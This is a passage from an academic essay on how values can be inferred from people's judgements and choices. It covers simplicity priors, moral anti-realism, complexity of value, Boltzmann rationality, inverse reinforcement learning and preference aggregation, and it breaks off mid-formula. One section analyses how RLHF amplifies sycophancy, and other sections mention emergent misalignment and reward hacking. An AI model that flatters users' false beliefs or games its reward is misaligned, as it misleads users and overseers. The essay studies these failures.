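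This applies the preference for simplicity to the data instead of the principles, and I doubt it would have helped Kant. "A husband has authority over his wife" yields very clear cases, and his neighbours would have judged them all alike. Powers admits that the recommendation isn't fully general, and that a case like the tractor could matter for some other reason.

Portmore (2023), in *Moral Theory*, warns against underfitting as well as overfitting, and denies that simplicity is itself a virtue. He recognises only four explanatory virtues: modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. On this view, one could still reject a numbered list of Anna's three exceptions, because it unifies nothing and predicts nothing about a twenty-first promise. But the clause "except promises to companies" unifies the exceptions and makes a prediction about the next promise, so its extra length would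 not count against it. Portmore also holds that we are justified in believing things are as they seem until we have grounds for doubt. Anna could then trust her judgements about companies until she had a reason to suspect them in particular.

### Whether a simpler theory is more likely to be true

Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* tries to explain why simplicity should count at all. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably worked together, because students working separately would hardly ever write the same one. A single moral principle might explain many moral facts in the same way.

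Take ten kinds of act that are all wrong, including injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return a kindness. If ten unrelated duties explain this, each kind of act could have been either wrong or permissible, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. If one feature, such as causing suffering, decides all ten, and there are 16 candidate features, there are only 16 patterns. If every pattern is equally probable, the actual one has a probability of 1/16 under the single principle and 1/1,024 under the separate duties. That favours the single principle by 64 to 1, so it can still be the more probable theory after contradicting a few of our judgements. How many it can contradict depends on how reliable the judgements are and how probable simple theories seemed beforehand.

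Zhao thinks this explains some old disagreements. W. D. Ross thought our basic duties were self-evident, so he kept a whole list of them. Michael Huemer thinks many intuitions come from bias and is willing to give up a large number of them for a better theory.

However, the calculation assumes that without a common principle, injuring somebody would be as likely to be permissible as wrong. Ross would hardly have accepted that. If he had given each of the ten acts a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, the actual pattern would have had a probability of 0.35, and the evidence would favour his separate duties by more than 5 to 1.

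Zhao's main claim is that any argument of this kind presupposes moral realism. He uses the term broadly, to mean the view that there are moral truths in a substantial sense, whether or not they depend on human minds. If there are no such truths, our judgements can't be inaccurate measurements of them, and a simpler theory can't be closer to them.

### What an anti-realist can answer

In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Carlsmith, himself an anti-realist, asks why we should fit general principles to our intuitions if there is no moral truth to find, instead of doing whatever seems right each time.

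Quasi-realists are anti-realists who think they can still talk about moral truth. For them, saying "it is true that theft is wrong" is just a way of condemning theft. They could then try to use the realist's argument from probability. Zhao doubts this would work, because Bayes' rule needs degrees of confidence. Condemnation varies only in strength, which already expresses how wrong we think something is. Perhaps being torn about an act could represent uncertainty about it, but it isn't clear why feeling torn should obey the laws of probability.

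Another answer is that simple principles are easier to use. Zhao replies that most people make everyday moral judgements without effort, while utilitarianism, which is very simple to state, can require enormous calculations. The appeal to convenience also leaves open how many judgements we should give up for it. His reply seems weaker for laws, since strangers have to apply them in roughly the same way.

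There may also be a moral reason to avoid arbitrary distinctions. Shelly Kagan imagines a slaveholder whose intuitions about when he must help someone being whipped fit a rule based on skin colour, but that fit does not justify the rule. Kagan would reject every moral distinction that no more general one explains, which would leave very few basic principles. But Zhao points out that most of us think drowning someone is worse than letting them drown, and would probably still think so even if nothing deeper explained the difference. Kagan's own theory also relies on an unexplained distinction, between doing the most good and doing less.

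Finally, an anti-realist may simply like unified principles. Zhao finds it strange to use this taste as a reason to condemn people who don't share it for refusing to kill one person to save five. Carlsmith doubts that such a taste could outweigh things like suffering and death even for the person who has it.

Consistency needs less defence than simplicity. As Carlsmith says, nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, whatever they believe about moral truth. But a person can follow a policy with a thousand exceptions. People can even have circular preferences, though someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay for a series of swaps and end up where they started. Advocates of coherence often say that fixing this saves money and loses nothing. Carlsmith objects that it means giving up one of the three preferences, and the person may care about each of them more than about the money.

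He thinks ethics is best understood as a very general way of deciding what to do. On that view, Anna could drop her exception for companies, but she would be adopting a new policy, and her old judgements would not have been evidence about anything. Zhao allows anti-realists to make modest repairs, such as removing distinctions they reject on reflection, but he sees no justification for giving up many judgements to get a simpler theory.

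### How much information values contain

Zhao's broad realism includes moral truths that depend on human minds. If moral truth does depend on human minds, how simple it is depends partly on what people are like, and some have long argued that people's values are very complicated.

Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, claims that no short set of goals, in the sense of low Kolmogorov complexity, would lead an AI to good results without further information from humans. He begins with a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty and adventure. There is good reason to doubt that everything on the list reduces to happiness. Giving people a little more freedom often makes them happier, but a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would look for the best way of producing it, such as a vast number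 of brains set to maximum happiness, and would have no use for freedom. This argument doesn't establish how long a full description of human values would be.

Yudkowsky also argues that we should expect attempts to reduce human values to something elegant to fail, because fewer than about one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be described in 990 bytes. But this assumes that human values are like a string picked at random. Most possible strings of labels are incompressible too, yet Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of real datasets.

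There is also an upper limit on the complexity of human values. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that with unlimited computing power one could simulate people and study their values to any precision, so the values can't contain much more information than the human genome, which is roughly 750 megabytes. This leaves out whatever history and social context add. The limit is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, which requires only that values don't fit on a page or so of code.

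Yudkowsky separately claims that values are fragile, meaning that a small omission can destroy most of what we care about. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to a phone number: dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to somebody 90 per cent similar to your friend. An AI with all our values except novelty might have everyone replay one perfect experience for ever. Complicated things aren't always fragile, though. A photograph takes megabytes to store but is still recognisable after losing many pixels. Fragility would make a strong simplicity prior dangerous, because the prior could remove a detail that mattered. Yudkowsky also worries that the training data may not settle such details.

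### The bottleneck argument

A 2026 essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that human values can be learned only if they are simple in at least one respect. It suggests that evolution passed human motivation through a small number of channels, so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. A short list of numbers would then describe what drives a person. Some inconsistency is to be expected, because compression loses information.

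The essay supports this with a theorem by Abbeel and Ng about a learner that watches an expert and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. The learner has enough demonstrations, m, if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

where ε is the shortfall in performance we will tolerate, δ is the probability of failure we will accept, and γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

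| Number of features | Looking about 10 steps ahead (γ = 0.9) | Looking about 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| k = 1,000 | 212 million | 21 billion |

Reducing the number of features from 1,000 to 10 cuts the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of nearly 200. The essay concludes that learning values would be hopeless with 1,000 dimensions, and hard but perhaps possible with 10.

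But the theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and the essay treats it as the number required. A better method might need far fewer. The theorem also guarantees only that the learner will perform nearly as well as the expert, which the learner can do without finding out what the expert values. And it assumes the features are already known, although finding them may be most of the work.

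Readers of the essay argued about this last problem. One supported the essay by citing emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on something narrow, such as writing bad code, makes it behave badly in general. Often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control the effect, which suggests that the model represents morality in a very small space. Another reader replied that a model probably has very few directions for "elephant" too, but you couldn't explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number, because the number is useful only to a system that already knows what elephants are.

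This seems right, and if so, Yudkowsky and the essay could both be correct. Anna's values might come down to ten weights on things like friendship and fairness, while describing those things could fill a library. The reader who had raised emergent misalignment answered that the description can't be endless, since some language models fit a decent approximation of goodness into about 8 gigabytes along with everything else they encode. That is still roughly ten times the size of the genome.

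The brain's innate rewards may be fairly simple, but a person can still learn complicated values over a long and complicated life. A bottleneck in the genes would limit Anna's innate rewards without limiting what she ends up caring about. I think this undermines the evolutionary part of the argument, though her values might still have few dimensions for some other reason.

The essay proposes asking people to make many comparisons about values and testing how well their earlier answers predict later ones. If their values have about ten dimensions, predictions should stop improving much after around 150 comparisons. Such a plateau would be interesting, but it would reflect only the dimensions on which the questions differed, so the test would not show whether people cared about novelty if no question involved it.

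### Describing people or correcting them

To learn more about Anna's exception, an observer can ask her about a fourth company. If she condemns the broken promise this time, her earlier excuses may have been slips. If she keeps excusing people through a dozen more companies, the exception is a stable part of how she judges. But her answers won't show whether she is right to make it, however many companies she is asked about, just as a slaveholder's sincere views about slavery are good evidence of what he values but terrible evidence of what is right.

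Hanson uses "error" to mean distance from moral truth. His argument therefore supports a policy of revising people's judgements, and if Zhao is right, only for those who believe there is such a truth. An observer who takes no view on moral truth and only wants to know what Anna values can use the same arithmetic, but the error rate then has to be the rate at which her judgements misrepresent her own values. Hanson's signs of error do not necessarily indicate this kind of error. For example, a judgement that favours Anna's own family may be biased, but it may also accurately reflect whom she cares about.

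The complexity thesis and the bottleneck argument are mostly about what people are like, so neither can be used to decide which judgements to correct. One of Anna's ten channels could be a prejudice, and a million-bit description of her values could include thousands of bits she would be glad to lose. The two arguments can affect how strongly a value learner should favour simple hypotheses about her. If her values are complicated and fragile, a learner that drops the exception for companies just because it makes the rule longer may badly misrepresent them. A designer who drops it because they think companies deserve honesty too is overruling her, and needs a moral argument for doing so.

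## Assuming that people choose roughly rationally

Anna's behaviour is evidence of her values only if it usually serves them, and nearly everyone who infers values from choices assumes that it does. This assumption rules out the hypothesis that Anna always does what she least wants, but it also makes her regular mistakes look like things she wants.

### Charity

Philosophers met this assumption when they asked how anyone could interpret a completely unknown language. Suppose a speaker points at a bus and utters a word. She may mean "bus", or she may mean "taxi" and be mistaken. Donald Davidson, in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), starts by assuming that speakers are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, a rule called the principle of charity. He thought interpreters had no alternative, because we can recognise a mistake only against a background of things the speaker gets right.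 Somebody wrong about everything to do with buses would hardly have beliefs about buses at all.

David Lewis applied similar reasoning to desires in a 1974 paper with the same title. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked what would settle Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis calls charity, is that Karl should believe and want roughly what he ought to, given the life he has led.

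Anna mends her coat and takes the bus to save money, so when she ignores her bank's letter about interest, we call it procrastination. If she never did anything to save money, we would have no reason to think she wanted the interest. An observer who doesn't assume Anna is at all rational therefore can't tell her values from her mistakes. This is a strong argument for assuming rough rationality, but it concerns her behaviour as a whole and doesn't show which of her choices are mistakes.

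Economists kept the demand for good reasons but accept any desires, provided the choices are consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces the tests for this consistency from Paul Samuelson's work in 1938 to a 1967 theorem by Afriat. Afriat proved that some utility function explains a finite record of purchases exactly when the record passes a consistency test. The test is mainly a check for cycles. If Anna buys apples when pears are cheaper, pears when plums are cheaper, and plums when apples are cheaper, no fixed ranking of the three explains her purchases. An advantage of this version of the assumption is that it can turn out to be false.

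### From choices to numbers

Real people fail such tests now and then, so most methods allow for errors. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(c) = exp(βU(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(βU(c′)) over all the options c′

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. Where outcomes are uncertain, U is the expected utility.

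With only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βU(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B)))) = σ(β(U(A) − U(B)))

This is the earlier formula for training reward models, with r = βU. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model and economists call it the binary logit. A reward model trained this way learns the annotators' utilities multiplied by an unmeasured β.

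Suppose Anna takes the bus rather than a taxi three days in four. The odds are 3 to 1, so the utility gap is ln 3 / β, or about 1.1 / β. If β is 1, the bus is worth 1.1 more to her than the taxi. If β is 0.5, it is worth 2.2 more. If β is −1, it is worth 1.1 less, and she usually takes the option she likes less. All three values predict the same journeys, so observing more of them can't tell us which is right. In this model, assuming rough rationality means requiring β to be positive.

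The size of β often doesn't matter for comparing gaps. If Anna also prefers cycling to the taxi nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is ln 9 / β, which is twice the first gap for any positive β. But this only works if β is the same for both choices. Suppose she chooses holidays carefully, with β = 2, and lunches carelessly, with β = 0.5. If she picks her favourite three times in four in both cases, the gap is about 0.55 for the holidays and 2.2 for the lunches. An observer using one β for everything would conclude that the two gaps are equal. Similarly, an annotator who clicks carelessly looks like one with weaker preferences.

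Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two reasons for choosing this formula over other ways of adding noise. It is the least committal distribution that matches certain facts about the observed behaviour, and it can describe an agent who has to spend energy finding out which option is best. The formula also obeys a rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a new option never changes the odds between two old ones. Economists have a well-known counterexample to this rule. Suppose Anna takes the bus and the taxi equally often, and the company paints half its red buses blue. The formula treats red and blue buses as separate options and predicts that she will now take the taxi only a third of the time, when we would expect her to still take it about half the time. Other random-utility models, which add a random disturbance to each option's utility and let the person pick the highest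 total, can avoid the problem by giving the two buses the same disturbance.

### What an observer can learn from a known model

When an action has later consequences, its utility has to include them. Skalse and Abate analyse the three standard models for such cases. The first assumes that the person always takes a best action. The second is the Boltzmann model, applied to the long-run value of each action. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which makes her avoid plans that work only if nothing goes wrong. For example, someone who sometimes misses connections might prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes.

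If Anna fits the Boltzmann or the causal entropy model exactly, an observer who knows her policy can work out how every possible policy ranks under her values. The observer still can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same, as with Anna's smooth rides and breakdowns. Both ambiguities are harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

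An observer learns less about Anna's preferences if she always takes the best action than if she sometimes makes random mistakes. If she takes the bus every day, the observer learns that she likes the bus best, but not whether she prefers the taxi or the bicycle. If she takes the bus 70 per cent of the time, the taxi 20 per cent and the bicycle 10 per cent, the observer can use the Boltzmann model to infer how she ranks all three. Random mistakes are useful evidence because people make fewer of them when more is at stake.

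These ambiguities stop being harmless when the environment changes, as with the unreliable bus. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they are exact opposites. After any change, however small, in the discount factor γ or in the probabilities of an action's outcomes, reward functions that fitted the same behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart.

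This can happen with potential shaping. Suppose Anna discounts each step by 0.90, and the observer has inferred a reward function that includes a shaping term with Φ = 1,000 for one state. Arriving in that state adds 0.90 × 1,000 = 900. Leaving it a step later subtracts 1,000, which Anna discounts to 900, so the two cancel. If a helper then plans with a discount factor of 0.91, leaving subtracts 910, and visiting the state looks 10 points worse than it is. If Φ were 1,000,000, it would look 10,000 points worse. A prior against enormous rewards would limit the damage, but that prior is another structural assumption.

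### How wrong the model can be

Nobody's behaviour fits these models exactly, so Skalse and Abate also ask how far behaviour can depart from them before inferences about reward fail. The model of perfect choice tolerates no departure. The Boltzmann model still gives the right ranking of policies if the observer has the wrong β, even if β varies with what the person values, but not if the observer makes any other kind of error. The causal entropy model likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on the bonus for unpredictability.

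An observer who needs to identify only the best actions, not rank all of them, needs only a much weaker condition. The person must take every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. This gives "roughly rational" a fairly exact meaning. Anna fails even this condition, because she usually ignores new letters when opening them would serve her better.

The results for discounting and for the environment are much worse. If the observer is even slightly wrong about Anna's discount factor or the environment she acts in, no guarantee keeps the error in the inferred reward function below 0.5, at which point the inferred function has almost nothing to do with the true one. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, since researchers often pick its value more or less arbitrarily. The proofs require such limited assumptions that new models of behaviour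 will probably have the same weakness.

But these results concern the worst case. Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can completely mislead an observer, but the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, and they accept that such people are unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them. So a better model of Anna is worth having, even though no realistic model comes with a guarantee.

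### Why regular mistakes are worse than random ones

An observer with enough data can average out random mistakes, but if the mistakes are regular, more data makes the observer more confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose Anna mistakenly ignores nine new letters out of ten. Using the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the observer estimates that opening a letter is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, less to her than ignoring it. The standard error of this estimate is about 1 after 10 letters. After 1,000 letters at the same rate, it is about 0.1, and the observer is practically certain that Anna dislikes opening letters.

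*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) deals with people's mistakes by including them in the model. Its agents can have false beliefs. Suppose Anna walks past an open café to one that closed last week. An observer who assumes she knows about the closure has to conclude that she likes the walk, or likes closed cafés. If the observer allows for false beliefs, they can conclude that she prefers the second café and doesn't know it has closed.

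Their agents can also be inconsistent over time. Most methods assume exponential discounting, in which each day's delay reduces value by the same proportion. Skalse and Abate point to a large body of research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In a simple version, a reward D days away is worth 1/(1 + D) of its full value. Say opening a letter takes Anna 5 points of effort and gives her 8 points of benefit a day later.

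| When she considers it | Effort feels like | Benefit feels like | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days ahead | 5/11 = 0.45 | 8/12 = 0.67 | Open it |
| On the day | 5 | 8/2 = 4 | Leave it |

So she sincerely plans to open the letter and then doesn't. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because the benefit always comes one day after the effort and the ratio of their discounted values never changes. An observer who assumes exponential discounting will conclude that opening the letter benefits her little or that she is extremely impatient.

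If the model includes such biases, stopping at a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café is consistent with preferring the café. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such choices, participants often attributed them to systematic lapses, which matched the model's explanations. But the method can correct only for biases that the modeller has included, and it can overcorrect, so that someone who simply loves doughnuts sometimes looks like a vegetarian with weak self-control.

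### Labellers who like agreement

Reward models are subject to the same problem on a large scale. Language models are often sycophantic, which means that they affirm a user's view even when it is false, and this often gets worse after training on human preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a bias among the labellers could cause it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

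When a user says something false, some possible answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake. For each pair with one answer of each kind, let P be the probability that labellers prefer the one that agrees. Shapira and colleagues average ln(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labellers exactly, the reward model gives agreement a higher average score than correction whenever this average is positive.

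The reward can favour correction even when labellers usually choose agreement. Suppose that in nine pairs they choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, and in a tenth, where agreement would be outrageous, they choose it 1 per cent of the time. On average they choose agreement 54 per cent of the time. But the log-odds of choosing agreement are about 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so their average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction.

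Training then magnifies any tilt in the labellers' choices. In an idealised version, the trained system's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(t × reward), where t measures how hard developers optimise. Suppose that in every pair, labellers choose the answer that agrees 55 per cent of the time, which implies a reward gap of 0.2, and that the original system agreed with false claims 30 per cent of the time. With t = 10, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the trained system agrees 76 per cent of the time. If the original system had almost never agreed with false claims, the trained system would still rarely agree with them with the same t.

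To see how common such tilts are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, or had the user challenge a correct answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

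The experiment supports the second half of the explanation better than the first. It measured reward models, not labellers, and a tilt in a reward model could also come from too little data or from the language model it was built from. Shapira and colleagues do cite an earlier study of labellers' preferences, in which answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after allowing for truthfulness. They suggest that labellers may find such answers more supportive, or may share the user's misconception.

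Their remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example with the 55 per cent preference, a penalty of 0.2 would bring agreement back to 30 per cent. But somebody has to decide which claims are false and whether agreeing with them is bad. The labels fit the hypothesis that people value being agreed with just as well as the hypothesis that they value the truth but give in to flattery. The standard formula always leads to the first hypothesis because it has no term for bias.

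### Whether noise is the right picture of human error

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much of this approach is mistaken. People's errors follow patterns, such as anchoring, sensitivity to losses and misjudging very small probabilities. Many everyday decisions are also too complex for anybody to solve perfectly, so people rely on rules of thumb. A modeller could list the known biases but would probably miss some. Learning the biases from behaviour is also a problem, because planner and reward can't be separated without further assumptions.

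One proposed structural assumption is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. This assumption gives more weight to planners that do well for the amount of thinking they require. It also treats choices made after long deliberation as better evidence than quick ones, which seems right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may avoid the problem with simplicity priors. It should at least count against a planner that reliably picks the worst option, since doing so takes as much thought as picking the best.

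However, the observer then needs to know how much effort thinking takes. If opening a letter takes effort worth c to Anna and the interest is worth v, ignoring the letter shows only that v is less than c. An observer who believes that paperwork exhausts her can still conclude that she strongly wants money, while one who believes it is easy for her will conclude that she hardly cares. Resource rationality is therefore most useful where somebody can measure the effort separately, for instance by timing people on similar forms.

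Other objections concern what the observer infers. A standard reward function adds up rewards for separate moments, so it can't easily express the value of keeping a promise. Whether it matters that Anna returns a book today depends on whether she promised to last week, so the description of today's situation would have to include that promise. A utility function over whole histories can express this value, but without further restrictions it again allows the hypothesis that Anna wants to do exactly what she does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people may have no preference between options that are too different to compare.

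They also argue that preferences aren't basic. On their account, a person evaluates the options in several respects, decides where possible how to trade these off, and then chooses. When deciding how to visit her sister, Anna might consider the price, the emissions and the length of the journey. A record of her choice leaves out these considerations, even though they would determine her choice in a new situation. This seems to be their best point, since assuming that people choose rationally does not solve de Font-Reaulx's problem of extending values to new cases.

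Finally, the theory of rational choice covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. In a way, this restores an idea from Lewis's principle of charity that economists dropped, that some things are more reasonable to want than others. But a good assistant would still have to know whether Anna wants her letters opened. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to compare everything on a single scale, and much practical work may be of this kind.

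### One score for many people

Even if every annotator is perfectly rational, a single score may not describe them together. The Bradley-Terry model requires that if most choices favour A over B and most favour B over C, then most favour A over C. Suppose three annotators rank a short, a thorough and a friendly answer as follows:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Thorough | Friendly |
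| 2 | Thorough | Friendly | Short |
| 3 | Friendly | Short | Thorough |

Two out of three people prefer the short answer to the thorough one, two out of three prefer the thorough answer to the friendly one, and two out of three prefer the friendly answer to the short one. No set of scores can represent this cycle. The model fits it best by giving all three answers the same score and predicting an even split for each pair.

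Pooling can also go wrong without a cycle. Rawat explains a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) about scores that are weighted sums of features. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators like detail and friendliness equally, while 40 per cent dislike detail and don't care about friendliness. If most of their comparisons are between answers that differ a lot in detail, a Bradley-Terry fit can give detail a positive weight and friendliness almost none. When one of two nearly identical answers is very slightly less detailed and a bit friendlier, both groups prefer it, the first because it is friendlier and the second because it has less detail, but the fitted score ranks it lower. The theorem shows that every rule in a broad class, including the standard way of training reward models, can overrule a unanimous preference like this.

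Developers can instead drop the score and train a *preference model*, which predicts the winner of each pair directly and can represent cycles. They can then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the example with three annotators, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Rawat also reports a proof that fitting one Bradley-Terry score to people with different preferences unavoidably loses some welfare, and that methods of this kind achieve the best possible worst-case guarantee.

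But the score has a statistical advantage, which Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, illustrate with a toy model. There are K answers to one prompt, which makes M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and annotators compare each pair n times. The true preferences do come from a score: the probability that answer i beats answer j is ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ. One analyst doesn't assume this and estimates each pair from its own n comparisons. The other assumes it, estimates each answer's score from its comparisons with all K − 1 others, and subtracts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

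without a score: √[ln(2M/δ) / 2n]

with a score: √[2(K − 1) ln(2K/δ) / (nK²)]

With 100 comparisons per pair and δ = 0.05, the limits are:

| Answers | Total comparisons | Largest error without a score | Largest error with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,500 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 495,000 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | about 50 million | 0.29 | 0.015 |

The ratio between the limits grows roughly with the square root of K. The largest error matters because training an AI system against these estimates will push it toward answers they overrate. A single badly estimated pair may be enough to allow reward hacking, in which the system scores well but fails at what people wanted.

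Formenti and colleagues offer this only as a heuristic argument. They compare upper limits on the errors, not the errors themselves, and real preference models are neural networks, which also carry information over from one pair to another. The example also assumes that a score fits the truth. If none does, some error remains however much data there is. With the three annotators, the score predicts ½ where the true share is ⅔, so it is off by ⅙. The analyst without a score can eventually do better, but with 100 answers, the upper limit on the error falls below ⅙ only after about 220 comparisons of each pair, or more than a million in total. With little data, assuming a slightly wrong score may be better.

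The choice also depends on whose preferences are being measured. The probability that A beats B could be the share of annotators who prefer A. Formenti and colleagues argue that it should be one decision maker's degree of confidence that they prefer A. On that reading, the cycle among the three annotators is not evidence that any one person's values are cyclic, and a designer who wants to learn one person's values has a fairly good reason to keep the score. But a designer who pools thousands of annotators is using the score as a voting rule and needs to justify choosing that rule.

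## Assuming that similar cases have similar value

The obvious way to predict what Anna would think of a case she has never faced is to assume smoothness, meaning that she would value it about as much as the cases it most resembles. An old moral principle counts in favour of this assumption, but it supports only a weaker claim.

### Treating like cases alike

Aristotle held that we should treat like cases alike, and courts do much the same when they extend a precedent to a new dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a traditional view that consistency in moral judgement means applying the same principle to similar cases. If Anna condemns one colleague for reading a private letter and excuses another who did the same, we expect her to point to a difference between the two cases.

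Learning from examples also depends on an assumption like this. If the value of each case were independent of all the others, an observer who had seen a hundred of Anna's judgements about broken promises would still know nothing about the next one, as with the lamp when every record was equally probable.

But Aristotle's rule covers only cases that are alike in every relevant respect. The smoothness assumption adds that a small relevant difference makes only a small difference to value. A judge who fines everyone driving at 51 km/h and nobody driving at 50 treats like cases alike but violates smoothness, because a difference of 1 km/h determines whether a driver is fined.

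The philosopher Martin Peterson has tried to express Aristotle's rule geometrically. His method converts people's ratings of how similar pairs of cases are into distances, then applies to each new case the principle that governs the nearest paradigm case. Shrader-Frechette, in a review of Peterson's *The Ethics of Technology*, objects that nobody can rate moral similarity without first knowing which features matter. Even if people agreed on the distances, the verdict can switch abruptly halfway between two paradigm cases.

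### Gaussian processes

The standard way to build smoothness into a prior is a Gaussian process, which Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, introduce with the example of somebody's preferred temperature at home. A value hypothesis is then a curve that gives a number to every temperature, and a Gaussian process is a prior over such curves. Before seeing any data, the observer gives the value at each temperature a bell-shaped distribution, centred here on 0. The values at different temperatures are correlated, and a formula called the kernel sets the correlation. A common choice is

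k = exp(−d² / 2l²)

where d is the distance between two cases and l is the length scale, which controls how quickly the correlation fades.

Suppose Anna rates 20 degrees at +1, and the observer treats the rating as exact. The expected value at any other temperature is then k times the rating, and the remaining variance is 1 − k².

| Distance from the rated case | Expected value if l = 0.5 | Expected value if l = 2 |
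|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

With a length scale of half a degree, the observer expects a value of 0.14 at 21 degrees and gives only a 55 per cent probability that the value is above zero. With a length scale of 2 degrees, the expected value is 0.88 and the probability is 97 per cent. The data are the same, so the difference comes from an assumption about how fussy Anna is. In a moral application, the length scale would be an assumption about how different two broken promises have to be before a judgement about one is no help in judging the other.

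Further ratings can test this assumption. If Anna also rates 21 degrees at +1, the two ratings together favour the longer length scale by about 3 to 1. If she rates it at −1, they favour the shorter one by more than 700 to 1. Practitioners usually pick the length scale that makes the data most probable. But using one length scale everywhere assumes that Anna cares as much about the difference between 10 and 11 degrees as about the difference between 20 and 21.

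People often find comparisons easier than ratings. If somebody prefers 20 degrees to 14, the observer can discard every curve on which 14 scores at least as high as 20. No simple formula describes the curves that remain, so Benavoli and Azzimonti sample tens of thousands of them. Their imaginary resident has three favourite temperatures, for exercising, working and relaxing. After 19 comparisons, with a length scale of 1.5 degrees, the observer couldn't tell whether the resident preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 40, the observer could be almost certain that the resident preferred 20, although nobody had asked about that pair.

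To allow for mistakes, the observer can keep every curve and model the probability of preferring x to y as Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / σ). Here u is the curve, σ is the amount of noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function much like the one in the Bradley-Terry model.

### Continuity and Lipschitz conditions

Economists make a related assumption in expected utility theory, called the continuity axiom. In its textbook form, it requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is two euros, B is one euro and C is death. The axiom then requires Anna to accept some gamble that could win her the extra euro, provided the risk of death is small enough. People do accept small risks of death for small gains, for example when they cross the road to buy cheaper bread.

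This version restricts how Anna responds to probabilities, but not how value changes between outcomes. She could value 20 degrees at 1 and anything warmer at −1 without violating it. Ok and Weaver (2021), in *Lipschitz Bernoulli Utility Functions*, begin with a stronger version that covers both. If each prospect in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and each sequence approaches a limit, then the first limit must be at least as good as the second. Anna's jump at 20 degrees breaks this rule. If she values 15 degrees at 0, she prefers 15 to 20.1, 20.01, 20.001 and so on, but she prefers 20, the limit of that sequence, to 15.

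The stronger axiom, together with the usual conditions on rational preference, guarantees a continuous and bounded utility function. Ok and Weaver find the bound too restrictive. Many economic models assume that people prefer a guaranteed sum to any gamble with the same average, and no bounded utility function can represent that preference over all possible gains and losses.

A utility function is Lipschitz if there is some number L such that, for all x and y,

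|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

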